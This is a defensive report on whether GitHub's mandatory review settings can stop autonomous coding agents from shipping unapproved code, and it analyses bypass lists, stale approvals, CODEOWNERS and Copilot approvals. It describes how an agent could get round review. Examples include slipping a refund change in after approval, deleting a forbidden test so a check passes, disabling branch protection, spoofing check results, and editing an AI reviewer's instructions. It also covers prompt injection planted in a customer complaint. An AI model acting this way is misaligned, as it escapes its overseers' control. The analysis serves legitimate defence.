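# Mandatory pull-request review as a limit on what autonomous coding agents can ship

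## Review of every change, and what a permission boundary requires

Many software teams require pull-request review, which means that no change can enter their main code until someone other than its author has read and approved it. The service that stores the code enforces this rule by blocking unapproved changes. Teams adopted the practice for human programmers, well before coding agents existed. A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task described in ordinary language. It reads and edits the existing code, runs commands and submits the result, often with nobody watching the steps in between.

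Mandatory review might limit agents if it applies to them as well as to people. An agent could then write any code but ship only what a separate party had approved. The team would not have to trust the agent or foresee its mistakes, as long as it controlled the one point that all of the agent's code must pass. But a team may not have such a point. Review developed for other purposes, and teams often left gaps in it that mattered little while the people writing the code were colleagues.

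### How a change reaches the main code

Programmers keep their code in a repository, which stores the files and a record of every earlier version. Each saved step in that record is a commit, which tools display as the lines added and removed since the previous one. A branch is a named line of commits. To work without disturbing others, someone starts a new branch, commits there, and later merges it, bringing its commits into another branch. The main branch usually holds the version that customers get, and in many companies software automatically copies whatever reaches it to the live servers.

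Suppose a web shop promises free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, and a customer who spent exactly 50 complains about a delivery charge. A developer starts a branch and corrects one line:

```
- free_delivery = total > 50
+ free_delivery = total >= 50
```

The new line accepts 50, where the old one required more than 50. The developer commits the correction and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch's commits into main, with a page for discussion, checks and approvals. The code host (the service that stores the repository, such as GitHub) runs automated tests on the proposal. A colleague reads the change and asks for a test of an order at exactly 50. The developer adds one in a second commit, which becomes the head commit, the latest revision of the pull request. The colleague approves that revision, the tests pass, and the developer merges the pull request.

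If the team has made main a protected branch, the host blocks the merge until a set of conditions, called the merge gate, is met. The example has two conditions, an approval and a required check. An approval is a recorded review in which an account accepts one particular revision, and a required check is an automated test or scan that must pass.

Reviewed changes are often small. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed about nine million changes reviewed at Google from 2014 to 2016. The median change touched 24 lines, more than a tenth touched a single line, and over 80% needed at most one round of comments. Fewer than a quarter had more than one reviewer.

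### From planned inspections to a standing rule

At first, teams had to organise each formal code review separately. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described inspections in which every participant had a defined role. Each inspection went through planning, an overview, preparation, a meeting with the author and reviewers in the same room, rework and follow-up. Inspections found defects, but they were slow and hard to arrange. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of Microsoft, cites an earlier finding that scheduling wasted 20% of the time a traditional inspection took.

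In *A Faceted Classification Scheme for Change-Based Industrial Code Review Processes*, Baum, Liskin and colleagues (2016) describe the lighter practice that displaced it. Its main characteristics, according to Baum and Schneider in *On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools*, are that the code changes from one unit of work determine what the reviewer looks at, and that rules or conventions replace many decisions that a manager used to make. When the rule covers every unit of work, the practice is called regular change-based review. A team that reviews every pull request works this way, so it never has to decide whether to hold a review.

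Planned inspections had nearly disappeared among the 240 commercial development teams that answered an online survey in February and March 2017. Of those teams, 78% reviewed code. Among the reviewing teams that described their process, 90% scoped each review to a code change, about 60% fit the fuller description of regular change-based review, and at most 2% did anything close to a Fagan inspection. Three quarters of the respondents worked in Germany, and many were recruited through a mailing list for software-craftsmanship enthusiasts, so 78% is probably too high for the industry as a whole. Standing rules or conventions for review also seem to help teams keep reviewing. Review had faded away in 3 of the 106 teams that had them, compared with 9 of the 68 where someone decided case by case. These numbers are small and come from a single point in time, so the rules may not be the cause.

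The survey's data on when teams review matter more for agents. Of the 133 teams that reported their timing, 72 reviewed a change only after its author had committed it to the shared codebase. A standing rule triggered many of those reviews, but it did not keep unreviewed code out.

*SSE 11 Software Reviews*, a set of lecture slides from the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany, also distinguishes review before the commit, which keeps all unreviewed code out of the repository, from review afterwards, which can let some in unless the team sets restrictions. The slides put pull requests in the second group. This is correct in a narrow sense, because a pull request's commits are already in the repository, on a separate branch. Only a restriction on merging keeps them out of main, and a team can use pull requests for years without turning that restriction on.

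### What teams wanted from review

Programmers at Google and Microsoft saw code review mainly as a way to improve code and find defects, not to restrain its author. The early Google employee who introduced review there told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. Finding bugs was a welcome but secondary benefit. Of the 873 Microsoft programmers who answered Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 44% gave finding defects as their first reason for reviewing and 39% gave improving the code. Smaller groups put sharing knowledge or keeping the team informed first.

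*An Industrial Case Study on Shrinking Code Review Changesets through Remark Prediction* (Baum, Herbold and Schneider, 2018) lists ten goals of code review, consolidated from earlier research. They include better code, fewer defects, learning for both author and reviewer, a sense of mutual responsibility and a record of why the code is as it is. None of the ten is to restrain an author the team has reason to distrust. The closest is compliance with quality-assurance guidelines, which 45% of teams in an earlier survey ranked last.

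Guarding the codebase appears in this literature as a minor purpose of review. Some Microsoft managers wanted review so that nobody could "secretly" make changes that might break the code. A set of notes on the Google study, *Modern code review*, lists accident prevention and "gatekeeping to protect other team's codebases" among the expectations of review, and an article on the same study, *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast*, mentions keeping arbitrary code out. These worries are mostly about a colleague who is careless or who strays into another team's area. The literature rarely covers an author that is hostile, or one that writes fluent code but is unreliable.

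### Four tests for a permission boundary

A permission boundary is a limit on an agent's actions that a system outside the agent enforces, whatever the agent intends and whatever instructions it has. A line in the agent's instructions telling it to keep away from main is therefore no boundary, because it works only if the agent complies. Required review can be one, if it passes four tests:

1. Every route into the protected branch passes through the merge gate.
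2. The party that approves a change is separate from the party that wrote it.
3. The approval covers exactly the code that enters the branch.
4. The party under constraint cannot change the review rules.

Code review tools differed on whether merging required approval long before coding agents arrived. Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, allowed a change to merge only after reviewers had explicitly approved it and an automated run had confirmed that it did not break the build. Microsoft's CodeFlow tracked who had signed off but did not stop authors from submitting without approval, as Sadowski and colleagues note in the same survey of tools. Even where approval is required, a change may bypass it through a commit sent straight to main, an administrator's override, or a second branch that also feeds the live servers.

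**Separate parties.** Auditors call this requirement separation of duties, meaning that whoever makes a change must not be the one who authorises it. Convenience features can weaken it. For example, Facebook's review tool, Phabricator, allowed a reviewer to take over a change and commit it personally. If the reviewer edits the code before committing it, no second party has reviewed those edits. Agents make the separation harder to establish because the code host identifies only accounts. An agent session (one running instance of an agent, with its own instructions and credentials) may act through a person's account, and one person may direct several sessions, so two accounts on a pull request may not represent two separate parties.

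**Exact coverage.** In the web shop example, the developer might add a third commit after the colleague's approval, and that commit might also raise the limit for automatic refunds. If the earlier approval still counts, the refund change reaches customers without anyone having approved it. Approvals and check results should therefore count as evidence for the merge only if they refer to the head commit.

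**Control of the rules.** The review rules consist of the platform's settings, the files that name required approvers for parts of the code, the definitions of the checks, and the scripts that read their results. Some of these are ordinary files in the repository, so an agent can edit them like any others. Overrides raise the same problem. At Google, a failed pre-commit check stopped a developer only until the developer explicitly overrode it. That is sensible for an engineer who knows why the check is wrong, but the check doesn't limit what an agent can ship if the agent can override it.

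Ordinary good review practice can fall far short of a permission boundary. Baum and colleagues studied a German company in 2018 that had about 18 full-time developers. Its ticket system made sure that every task came up for review, but only after developers had committed their changes to the shared code. Reviewers commonly made minor corrections themselves. Most changes needed one reviewer, and working in pairs reduced that number by one, so a change written by two people together could need no reviewer. This was reasonable for colleagues who shared responsibility for the code, but it would not work as a limit on an agent, because the agent's code would be in the shared code before anyone had approved it.

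Even a gate that passes all four tests controls only what enters the branch. Approving an agent's plan, or individual commands while it works, is a separate control that applies earlier.

### Three reasons for a bad change

An agent may make a mistake and submit a bad change without anyone intending harm. For example, an agent asked to fix the delivery charge might misread the complaint and make delivery free on orders of 5 euros. The fault looks much like one a tired programmer might produce.

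The agent may also have read text that manipulates it. The complaint came from outside the shop, and whoever wrote it could have planted an instruction to send customers' addresses to another server. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of input, so the agent may follow the planted instruction as if it came from the team. The attacker can also ask for a change that looks routine to a reviewer.

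The agent may also pursue its task against instructions. Suppose the team has told it to leave the existing tests alone, but one of them still expects a charge at exactly 50 euros, so the required check fails. The agent deletes the test, the check passes, and the delivery bug is fixed. The agent has finished the job by a means the team had ruled out, even though no outsider interfered and it understood its instructions.

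A merge gate that passes the four tests keeps all three changes from shipping without approval, because it works the same way whatever the reason behind the change. But the reason affects how the gate is most likely to fail. Catching an error depends mainly on the reviewer's attention. A planted instruction can also target the reviewer, especially if the reviewer is another language model reading the same complaint. An agent that works around prohibitions may eventually try to change the gate itself, so control of the rules is the most important test in that case.

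### Enforcement and judgment

Settings and logs can show whether the gate admitted only approved code, but the quality of the approvals depends on what reviewers notice. If a reviewer glances at the change that leaks addresses and approves it, enforcement worked but the reviewer's judgment failed, and stricter settings will not fix that. If an administrator sends a flawless fix straight to main, the gate can be bypassed, and careful reviewers cannot make up for that because they never see the change.

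The older evidence on reviewers' judgment is sobering. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments from Microsoft by topic. Code improvements accounted for 29%, defects for 14%, and security for only five comments. Most of the defects were small logic errors. One senior developer told them that some reviewers commented on formatting and missed security problems in the same code. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, examined nine industrial and 23 student reviews and found that 75% of the defects found did not affect the software's visible behavior. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues found about the same proportion for more than 1,400 changes in two open-source projects.

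These counts record what reviewers raised, not what they missed, so none of them is a miss rate. The 75% isn't a failure either, because easier maintenance was one of the things teams wanted. Still, the counts suggest that an approval is weak evidence that the code contains nothing harmful, partly because changes are hard to understand. In the Microsoft survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and interviewees said they went to talk to the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases. When an agent wrote the change, the reviewer may have only the agent to ask.

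This research also studied developers who, as far as anyone knew, meant well. Baum and colleagues found rules that would have let reviewers at the German company skip 25% of the parts of changes while losing only about 1% of review remarks, and they argued that missing a few remarks is often acceptable if the savings are large enough. That seems right for ordinary defects, but the rules were based on where honest developers had made mistakes, and an attacker who knew them could have an agent put a harmful line in the quarter that reviewers skip.

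## How GitHub enforces review before a merge

GitHub requires no review until a repository's administrators turn the requirement on. They can do so through branch protection rules (described in GitHub's *About protected branches*) or the newer rulesets (described in GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*). The review settings are nearly the same in both, but only one branch protection rule can apply to a branch at a time, while several rulesets can apply together. Private repositories need a paid plan for either, so a small company with a private repository on the free plan cannot enforce review before a merge.

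These settings are based on accounts and permissions, and they apply equally to people and agents, except for a few rules specific to GitHub's own agent, Copilot. Whether they form a permission boundary depends on which accounts the agent can use and which approvals count under the rules.

### Closing the routes into the branch

Two settings largely determine whether every change to a branch must go through review. One requires a pull request, and the other sets how many approvals it needs. With required approvals on, collaborators can change the protected branch only through a pull request that enough reviewers with write permission have approved. With both settings off, anyone who can write to the repository can push commits straight to main. A ruleset can also require a pull request without requiring any approvals, which lets an agent open a pull request and merge it a second later.

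The rules cover only branches whose names match a pattern the administrator wrote, so a second branch that deploys to the live servers needs a matching pattern too. Force pushes can also bypass review, because they replace a branch's history and can point it at commits no one approved. GitHub blocks them on protected branches unless an administrator allows them.

A reviewer with write access can also block a merge by requesting changes. The block lasts until that reviewer approves or someone else with write access dismisses the review. Dismissal is useful when the reviewer is away, but it also lets an agent with write access override objections to its own pull request. An optional setting restricts dismissal to named people or teams.

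### Who may skip the rules

By default, branch protection does not apply to administrators or to custom roles with a bypass permission. Turning on "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" removes this exemption. While the setting is off, an administrator, or an agent that has the administrator's login, can merge a pull request that nobody has approved.

Rulesets allow exceptions through a bypass list, which can name roles, teams or GitHub Apps (software with its own identity on GitHub). An entry can carry the option "For pull requests only". GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* explains that the account must then open a pull request, which leaves a trail, but can still skip the other rules. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced an exemption that lets an account skip enforcement silently, whereas an ordinary bypass takes a deliberate action and leaves prominent audit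 signals. GitHub recommends the exemption for trusted, high-volume automation such as migration bots. A team might well put a busy coding agent in that category, and the review requirement would then no longer apply to it.

The bypass settings help meet the first test, but they also bear on the fourth, that the party under constraint cannot change the rules. Anyone with administrator access, or with a custom role that may edit repository rules, can change or delete them. An administrator can therefore turn off a setting that binds administrators. In *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), the technical lead of a fintech startup describes agents turning off such a setting there.

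### Making the approver a separate party

GitHub's one fixed rule on separating authors from reviewers is that the account that opened a pull request cannot approve it, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*. Approvals from accounts without write access do not count towards the review requirement.

The fixed rule prevents only the account that opened a pull request from approving it, even if other accounts wrote some of the code. Suppose a developer, Ana, opens a pull request and an agent with its own account adds three commits to her branch. The agent did not open the pull request, so it can approve it, including its own commits. If the team requires one approval, the agent's approval meets that requirement.

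An optional setting narrows this gap by requiring someone other than whoever made the latest push to approve it. Without this setting, whoever pushed last can also approve the pull request, unless they opened it. The setting makes the agent's approval in the example insufficient, but only while the agent's account is the last to have pushed. If a colleague then pushes a typo fix to the same branch, the agent's approval suffices again.

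Both rules compare accounts, so two agents with separate accounts can satisfy them. A team that wants a person's judgment has to require approval from specific people.

**Code owners.** A file called `CODEOWNERS` assigns parts of the repository to people or teams. For the web shop it could be two lines long:

```
*            @webshop/developers
/.github/    @webshop/maintainers
```

The first line makes the developers owners of every file. The second makes the maintainers owners of the `.github` directory, which holds the automation files and `CODEOWNERS` itself. If several lines match a file, GitHub uses the last one. When the setting "Require review from Code Owners" is on, a pull request needs an owner's approval for the files it changes. When it is off, GitHub still asks the owners for a review, but an approval from any other account with write access is enough.

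According to GitHub's *About code owners*, GitHub reads the `CODEOWNERS` file from the branch that the pull request would change, so an agent cannot name itself an owner in the same pull request that it wants approved. It could do so in an earlier pull request if `CODEOWNERS` has no owner of its own, so GitHub advises giving the file one. Mistakes in `CODEOWNERS` weaken the review requirement but do not block merges. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax, assigns nobody if the named owner does not exist or lacks access, and does not load a `CODEOWNERS` file over 3 MB. Changes to a file without an owner need only an ordinary approval. When a line names several owners, approval from any one of them is enough, so an agent account listed among them can give the required owner approval.

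Some teams deliberately make an agent a code owner. dashecorp's *Governance patterns*, a software project's account of its own setup, describes a review bot that owns most files and whose approval meets the one-review requirement. A human operator owns the infrastructure files and the files that define the agents. The project presents this as a human veto over sensitive paths. In its sample `CODEOWNERS` file, however, only the catch-all line covers `CODEOWNERS` itself, so the bot owns it. An agent could therefore propose removing the human from that file, and the bot could approve the change.

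**Required teams.** A ruleset can also require approvals from up to 15 specific teams, each for its own set of files. The number of approvals required from each team can be set from zero to ten. At zero, GitHub notifies the team but doesn't wait for its approval. Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, recommends requiring one approval from a team made up only of humans. Required teams have an advantage over code owners because the requirement is stored in the repository's settings, not in a file that a pull request can edit. They are available only for repositories that belong to an organisation.

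Both methods help meet the second test. If a repository uses neither, any account with write access can give the one required approval, as long as it did not open the pull request.

### Tying the approval to the code

Exact coverage, the third test, depends mainly on the setting that dismisses stale approvals. When a reviewer approves a pull request, GitHub records its diff, the lines it would add and remove. With the setting on, GitHub dismisses the approval if the diff later changes, and the pull request needs a new one. Without it, the old approval still counts. The Open Source Security Foundation's guidance, *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, warns that an attacker could exploit this just before a merge.

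The diff can also change without a push to the pull request, because GitHub computes it from the merge base, the last commit that the branch and main have in common. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that approvals would lapse if a new merge base brings in changes nobody reviewed. In the same update, GitHub stopped combining approvals across pull requests, a practice that had allowed merges into a protected branch without an approved pull request. If stale-approval dismissal or latest-push approval is on, GitHub also rejects a merge commit made by hand unless its contents exactly match the merge GitHub would have made.

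Reviewers lose time when GitHub dismisses their approvals. At Manji's startup, new commits led GitHub to dismiss 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests in less than three weeks. In 29 of those cases, the new commit had only merged main into the branch to bring it up to date.

GitHub offers latest-push approval as a compromise for large pull requests with many reviewers. Old approvals stay in place, and only the latest push needs a new one. Suppose the web shop requires two approvals, Ana and her colleague Ben both approve, and the agent pushes again. Ana's renewed approval is enough, and Ben's still counts although he has never seen the latest code. GitHub says that dismissing stale reviews is safer for teams worried about unapproved content getting into approved pull requests. Manji did not test whether GitHub treats a routine branch update as a push that needs review.

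### Required checks and merge queues

Required checks are relevant to two of this report's tests, exact coverage and control of the rules. Without required checks, GitHub lets an approved pull request merge even if its automated tests fail.

GitHub treats a required status check as passed if it ended as successful, skipped or neutral, so a test that never ran may satisfy the requirement. Any person or integration with write permission can also set the state of any check, so an agent with that permission could report a success under the name of a check that failed. To prevent this, an administrator can name the app that must report the result.

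Even when the result must come from a named app, a pull request may be able to change the test itself. Many teams run their tests on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, which are defined in repository files called workflows. A pull request can change a workflow along with the code it tests, so the right app may report the result of an empty test. This is a good reason to give the workflow files a human code owner, as the second line of the web shop's file does.

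Checks also go out of date when the main branch changes. Suppose one pull request renames the variable `total` and another adds a line that uses the old name. Each passes its tests, but the code breaks once both are merged. GitHub's strict setting requires a branch to include the latest main before it merges, which forces a new test run. Under the loose setting, the problem shows up only after the merge.

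A merge queue does the same job for busy repositories. Once a pull request has met the branch's other requirements, someone with write access adds it to the queue, and GitHub tests it together with the latest main and everything ahead of it. Without a queue or the strict setting, checks cover the proposed change but not the code that results from merging it. Neither requires a person to review the merged code, so when the third test is applied to human approval, it always concerns the diff.

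### What an agent's permissions allow

GitHub lets the owner of an app or access token choose its permissions one by one. The table lists the ones that matter for an agent, all of which grant write access.

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Push a branch | Contents |
| Change a workflow file | Contents and Workflows |
| Open a pull request | Pull requests |
| Submit a review, including an approval | Pull requests |
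| Merge a pull request | Contents |
| Report a check result as a commit status | Commit statuses |
| Change or remove branch protection | Administration |

An agent that does ordinary coding work needs to push branches and open pull requests. Opening a pull request requires write access to "Pull requests". GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* lists the same permission for submitting a review, including an approval. GitHub has no narrower permission that would let an agent propose changes but not approve them. Pushing and merging also require the same permission, "Contents".

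The two permissions an agent needs for its job therefore also let it approve other accounts' pull requests and merge anything that passes the gate. Because the permission system doesn't separate writing code from shipping it, Manji concludes that the rule that counts approvals has to. He proposes a code-owner file that lists only people, so that agents can still review but their approvals don't satisfy the gate. His company had not yet tried this when he wrote.

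GitHub's *REST API endpoints for protected branches* places branch protection under the "Administration" permission, and according to an older GitHub list, changing it requires write access. A coding agent doesn't ordinarily need this permission, and withholding it is the simplest step a team can take for the fourth test. Withholding the "Workflows" permission also helps, because GitHub requires it for apps that edit workflow files.

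Open-source projects can also deny the agent's bot account write access to the repository. Like any outside contributor, it then proposes changes from a fork, a copy of the repository under another account. It can comment on pull requests and approve them, but its approval does not count toward the required reviews and it cannot merge.

### Three identities for an agent

The easiest arrangement is to let the agent use a person's login, because it runs on a developer's machine and uses whatever credentials it finds there. This is also the weakest arrangement, because GitHub cannot tell an agent using a person's account or token from that person, as Charlie Labs warns its customers. A rule that counts only people's approvals will count the agent's too, and if the person is an administrator, so is the agent. A token with fewer permissions can keep the agent away from the settings, but an approval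 sent with that token still appears as the person's own.

Sharing a login also causes trouble for honest users. If a developer who works alone runs an agent through their own account, GitHub treats them as the author of every pull request the agent opens, so they cannot approve any of them. They have to drop the approval requirement or bypass it as an administrator. If the agent has its own account, the developer can review its work normally.

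An agent can also run inside a GitHub Actions workflow. GitHub gives each workflow run a temporary credential, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and records what the run does under a built-in account. Developers could once use this account to bypass review. A developer could open a pull request and have a workflow approve it, which met the requirement because the approval came from a different account.

In January 2022 GitHub introduced a setting that lets an organisation's administrator stop approvals from GitHub Actions from counting towards required reviews. These approvals still count by default, because GitHub wanted to avoid breaking existing workflows. In May 2022 GitHub extended the setting to cover opening pull requests as well (GitHub, 2022).

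The default is now the reverse. According to GitHub, workflows in a new organisation can neither create nor approve pull requests, and the built-in token can only read the repository's contents and packages. Anyone with write access can widen the token's permissions by editing the workflow file, but administrators control whether workflows can create and approve pull requests. The documented default applies to new organisations, so older ones should check their settings. A single switch controls both creating and approving, so teams that want an agent in a workflow to open pull requests with the built-in token must also allow approvals and rely on the counting rule to exclude them.

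**A separate GitHub App** has its own name in the record and starts with no permissions, so the team can grant it only "Contents" and "Pull requests". For separation of duties, the agent should use an installation token, so that its access depends only on the app's permissions. If it uses a user token, the app acts on behalf of a person, so GitHub records the activity as that person's and allows only what both the app and the person may do.

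A separate app is the best of these identities, but its main use is to make the other rules workable, because it gives the agent its own name, which the team can leave out of the code-owner file and the bypass list. If the team requires one approval from any account with write access, a second app that reviews code may still be able to give it.

### One pull request under two configurations

The web shop's agent has its own GitHub App, with write access to contents and pull requests. The agent is trying to fix the free-delivery bug. Ana and Ben are the shop's developers, and nobody bypasses the review requirement.

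The weak configuration requires a pull request, one approval and a check called `test`. The strong one also dismisses stale approvals, requires someone other than the last pusher to approve the latest push, and requires approval from a code owner. The CODEOWNERS file lists only Ana and Ben. The right-hand columns show whether the merge button works after each step.

| Step | Weak configuration | Strong configuration |
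|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent pushes revision A, the delivery fix, and opens a pull request. `test` passes. | No: there is no approval | No: there is no approval |
| 2. The agent tries to approve the pull request. | No: GitHub refuses the author's approval | No: GitHub refuses the author's approval |
| 3. Ana approves revision A. | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The agent pushes revision B, which also raises the limit for automatic refunds. `test` starts again. | No: `test` has not finished | No: GitHub has dismissed Ana's approval, and `test` has not finished |
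| 5. `test` passes on revision B. | **Yes: Ana's approval of A still counts** | No: there is no current approval |
| 6. A review agent with its own account and write access approves revision B. | Yes | No: the review agent is not a code owner |
| 7. Ana notices the refund change and pushes revision C, which removes it. `test` passes. | Yes | No: GitHub has dismissed the review agent's approval |
| 8. Ana approves revision C. | Yes | No: Ana made the latest push |
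| 9. Ben approves revision C. | Yes | Yes |

Under the weak configuration, the refund change can ship at step 5 because the agent has write access to contents and can merge it without help. It could do so seconds after the test passes, long before Ana looks again. Anyone merging through GitHub's API can specify the revision they expect, and GitHub refuses the merge if the head commit is different. This protects a careful colleague from merging a late push, but it doesn't restrain the agent, which can specify revision B or leave the field empty.

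The strong configuration depends on its settings working together. Suppose the team turns off dismissal of stale approvals because it believes latest-push approval already covers new commits. At step 6, Ana's approval of revision A would still stand and would satisfy the code-owner rule. The review agent's approval of revision B would satisfy the latest-push rule, since a different account pushed that revision. By GitHub's description of the two rules, revision B could then merge without any person having seen it. A rule that requires human approval therefore needs dismissal as well, because the person may otherwise have approved only an earlier revision.

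Steps 7 to 9 show how the strong configuration can delay even a small fix. Ana's correction only removes a bad line, but the shop still needs a second developer to approve it. In a team of two, the delivery fix would have to wait if Ben had the day off. Delays like this tempt administrators to use the bypass.

### GitLab's approval rules

GitLab, another widely used code host, calls a pull request a merge request and enforces review with similar features. tenthirtyam's *CODEOWNERS* (2026), a guide to code-owner files, notes that GitLab also uses these files for merge request approvals. In GitLab's *Advise that Approvers cannot approve their own Merge Requests*, an issue from about 2017, a user points out that because authors cannot approve their own work, a project with one approver gets stuck whenever that approver is the author. A lone developer whose agent shares their login has the same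 problem on GitHub. The four tests apply to both hosts, but GitLab's defaults may differ from GitHub's, so a team on GitLab has to check its own settings for each test.

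## Copilot, and whether an AI reviewer counts as the second person

GitHub sells both a coding agent and a code reviewer under the name Copilot. The agent, now called Copilot cloud agent, takes a task from an issue or a comment, works on it in an isolated environment on GitHub's servers, and opens a pull request. The reviewer, Copilot code review, reads pull requests and comments on them. Until September 2026, neither could give an approval required for merging, because GitHub barred the agent from approving anything and the reviewer's comments did not count as approvals. Administrators can now let the reviewer submit approvals that count, so a team that requires one approval can meet that requirement without a second person reading the code.

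### What GitHub's agent cannot do

GitHub gave its own agent narrower powers than an ordinary GitHub App needs for the same work. According to GitHub, the agent cannot approve or merge a pull request, and it cannot mark its own draft as ready for review, so a person must do that too. If someone mentions `@copilot` on an existing pull request, the agent can push only to that pull request's branch. Otherwise, it can push only to a new branch whose name begins with `copilot/`. Only people with write access can set the agent to work, and the agent is subject to the repository's branch protection.

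The service that runs the agent enforces these limits, so they hold regardless of what instructions the agent has read. In the web shop's weak configuration, the shop's own app could merge the refund change seconds after the test passed. Copilot's agent could push the same change after Ana's approval, but a person would have to merge it. Requiring a person helps only if that person notices that Ana approved an earlier revision.

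### Why the requester's approval does not count

When Copilot opens a pull request, GitHub's ban on approving one's own pull request applies to Copilot, not to the person who asked for the work. Without a further rule, Ana could ask the agent to raise the refund limit, then approve and merge the pull request herself. GitHub would show one account as the author and another as the approver, although Ana had made every decision.

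GitHub closes this gap with a rule specific to its own agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the requester's approval of a Copilot pull request does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve it. *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, a Microsoft training unit, gives the purpose as "maintaining required approvals". GitHub also names the requester as co-author of the agent's commits, in effect treating the person who asks for a change as one of its writers.

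The rule works because GitHub can identify who asked its own agent for the change. If a team runs a different agent through its own GitHub App, GitHub can identify only the app's account, so whoever wrote the agent's instructions can approve the result. A separate app helps a lone developer, but on a larger team it lets one developer ship the agent's changes without anyone else's review.

Even for Copilot, the rule excludes only the approval of the person who asked for the pull request. Suppose Ana requests the delivery fix, and Ben then tells the agent in a comment to raise the refund limit as well. As GitHub words the rule, Ben's approval still counts, although he asked for the refund change. Requiring approval from someone other than the last pusher doesn't exclude Ben either, because Copilot made the last push.

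### Approvals from Copilot's reviewer

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes two features added on 1 September 2026, in public preview for paid Copilot plans. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, which does not affect the merge gate. Copilot can also submit an approval that counts toward the required number, as a colleague's would. This second feature is off by default, and administrators control it at three levels.

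| Level | What its administrators can choose |
|---|---|
| Enterprise | Keep Copilot's approvals off everywhere, or let each organisation decide |
| Organisation | Turn them on or off for all repositories, turn them on for specific ones, or let repository administrators decide |
| Repository | Turn them on or off, and choose which file paths Copilot may approve |

If the organisation lets each repository decide whether to allow Copilot's approvals, an agent with a repository administrator's login could turn them on, get one, and turn them off again. The agent could not do this with that login if the organisation had turned them off for all its repositories. A team that wants a person's approval should make the choice at a level where none of its agents' credentials can change it.

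The web shop could start cautiously by using path limits to let Copilot approve changes to its help pages, while still requiring a person to approve changes to the payment code. But paths are a rough guide to risk, because the delivery fix and a higher refund limit might be in the same file.

When someone pushes new commits, GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval "just like a human reviewer's". But GitHub dismisses a human reviewer's approval only if the optional setting for stale approvals is on. Teams should turn that setting on, because Copilot's approvals may not lapse without it.

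After a dismissal, the author can ask Copilot for another review, and a team can have Copilot review every push automatically. GitHub says a review usually takes less than 30 seconds, so an agent could revise and resubmit many times in an hour. Resubmitting is useful when Copilot's objections are sound, but it also gives a harmful change repeated chances to pass. If a reviewer caught a harmful change 80% of the time, independently on each attempt, the chance of it passing at least once in five attempts would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Real attempts are probably not independent. Still, a colleague who had rejected the same change twice would probably become suspicious, whereas nothing in this process guarantees that Copilot will review later attempts more strictly.

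Copilot's approval does not override the other review settings. In the web shop's strong configuration, only Ana and Ben are code owners, so one of them still has to approve. In the weak configuration, Copilot's approval is enough.

### Can Copilot approve its own agent's work?

GitHub has not made clear whether the reviewer's approval counts on a pull request that Copilot's agent wrote. The general ban on approving one's own pull request may not prevent it, because the ban is based on accounts and the reviewer has its own, `copilot-pull-request-reviewer[bot]`. GitHub could have added a special rule, as it did for requesters, but did not mention one in its announcement. Five days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended full automatic reviews to the agent's pull requests, which had previously received more limited ones, but that change did not concern approvals. A team can test its own setup by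 having the agent open a harmless pull request in a test repository and checking whether Copilot's approval allows the merge. Until then, it is safer to assume that the approval counts.

If an AI reviewer counts as the second person, the requester rule loses most of its effect. Ana could ask for a change, let Copilot write and approve it, and merge it herself. Her approval still wouldn't count, but she would no longer need it.

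A ban on Copilot approving its own agent's work would only partly solve this. Ana could run a different agent on her own machine, open the pull request under her own account, and get Copilot's approval. If a repository requires one approval and accepts Copilot's, one person can ship code alone, whichever tool wrote it.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, sells both coding agents and approval agents. In a forum thread, *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user complained that Cursor's automatic approver could not approve pull requests from other Cursor automations. The user asked for a different identity for reviewing and considered setting up a separate GitHub App to provide one. A second identity would satisfy a rule that the author and approver must use different accounts, but it would not make the reviewer's judgment more independent.

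Cursor appears to want its approver to accept its own agent's work. In *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, Reid_Greer reported that the approver had turned down a low-risk change from Cursor's cloud agent even though the automated bug check had passed. The approver had looked for a comment the bug checker had not left. Cursor replied that it had changed this behavior and asked whether clean pull requests from its cloud agent were now being approved automatically.

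### Who controls the reviewer's instructions

Teams can guide Copilot's reviews with instruction files in the repository, such as `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, `AGENTS.md` and `REVIEW.md`. Before the September change, GitHub documented that the reviewer read its custom instructions from the base branch, which the pull request would change. According to the newer documentation, it reads them from the head branch, which contains the proposed changes. GitHub offers this as a convenience, since developers can test new instructions before merging them.

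Copilot reads its instructions from the pull request's own branch, which is a weakness once its approval counts. A web shop's coding agent could raise the refund limit and, in the same pull request, add a line to the instructions saying that the team has already agreed to the new limit. Copilot would then review the change under instructions written by the agent that made it. GitHub avoids this problem for `CODEOWNERS` by reading that file from the base branch.

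A team can protect the instruction files by giving them human code owners and leaving them out of the paths that Copilot may approve. The `/.github/` line in the web shop's code-owner file covers only that directory. Copilot also reads `AGENTS.md` from the top level of the repository, as well as `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md` and `REVIEW.md`, so those files need protection too.

### What SLSA and SOC 2 require

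Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a security framework for producing and distributing software. Its strictest level for source code requires two trusted persons to agree to a change before it enters a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, and treats authorised automation as a separate role. If Ana writes a change and Copilot approves it, only one trusted person has agreed.

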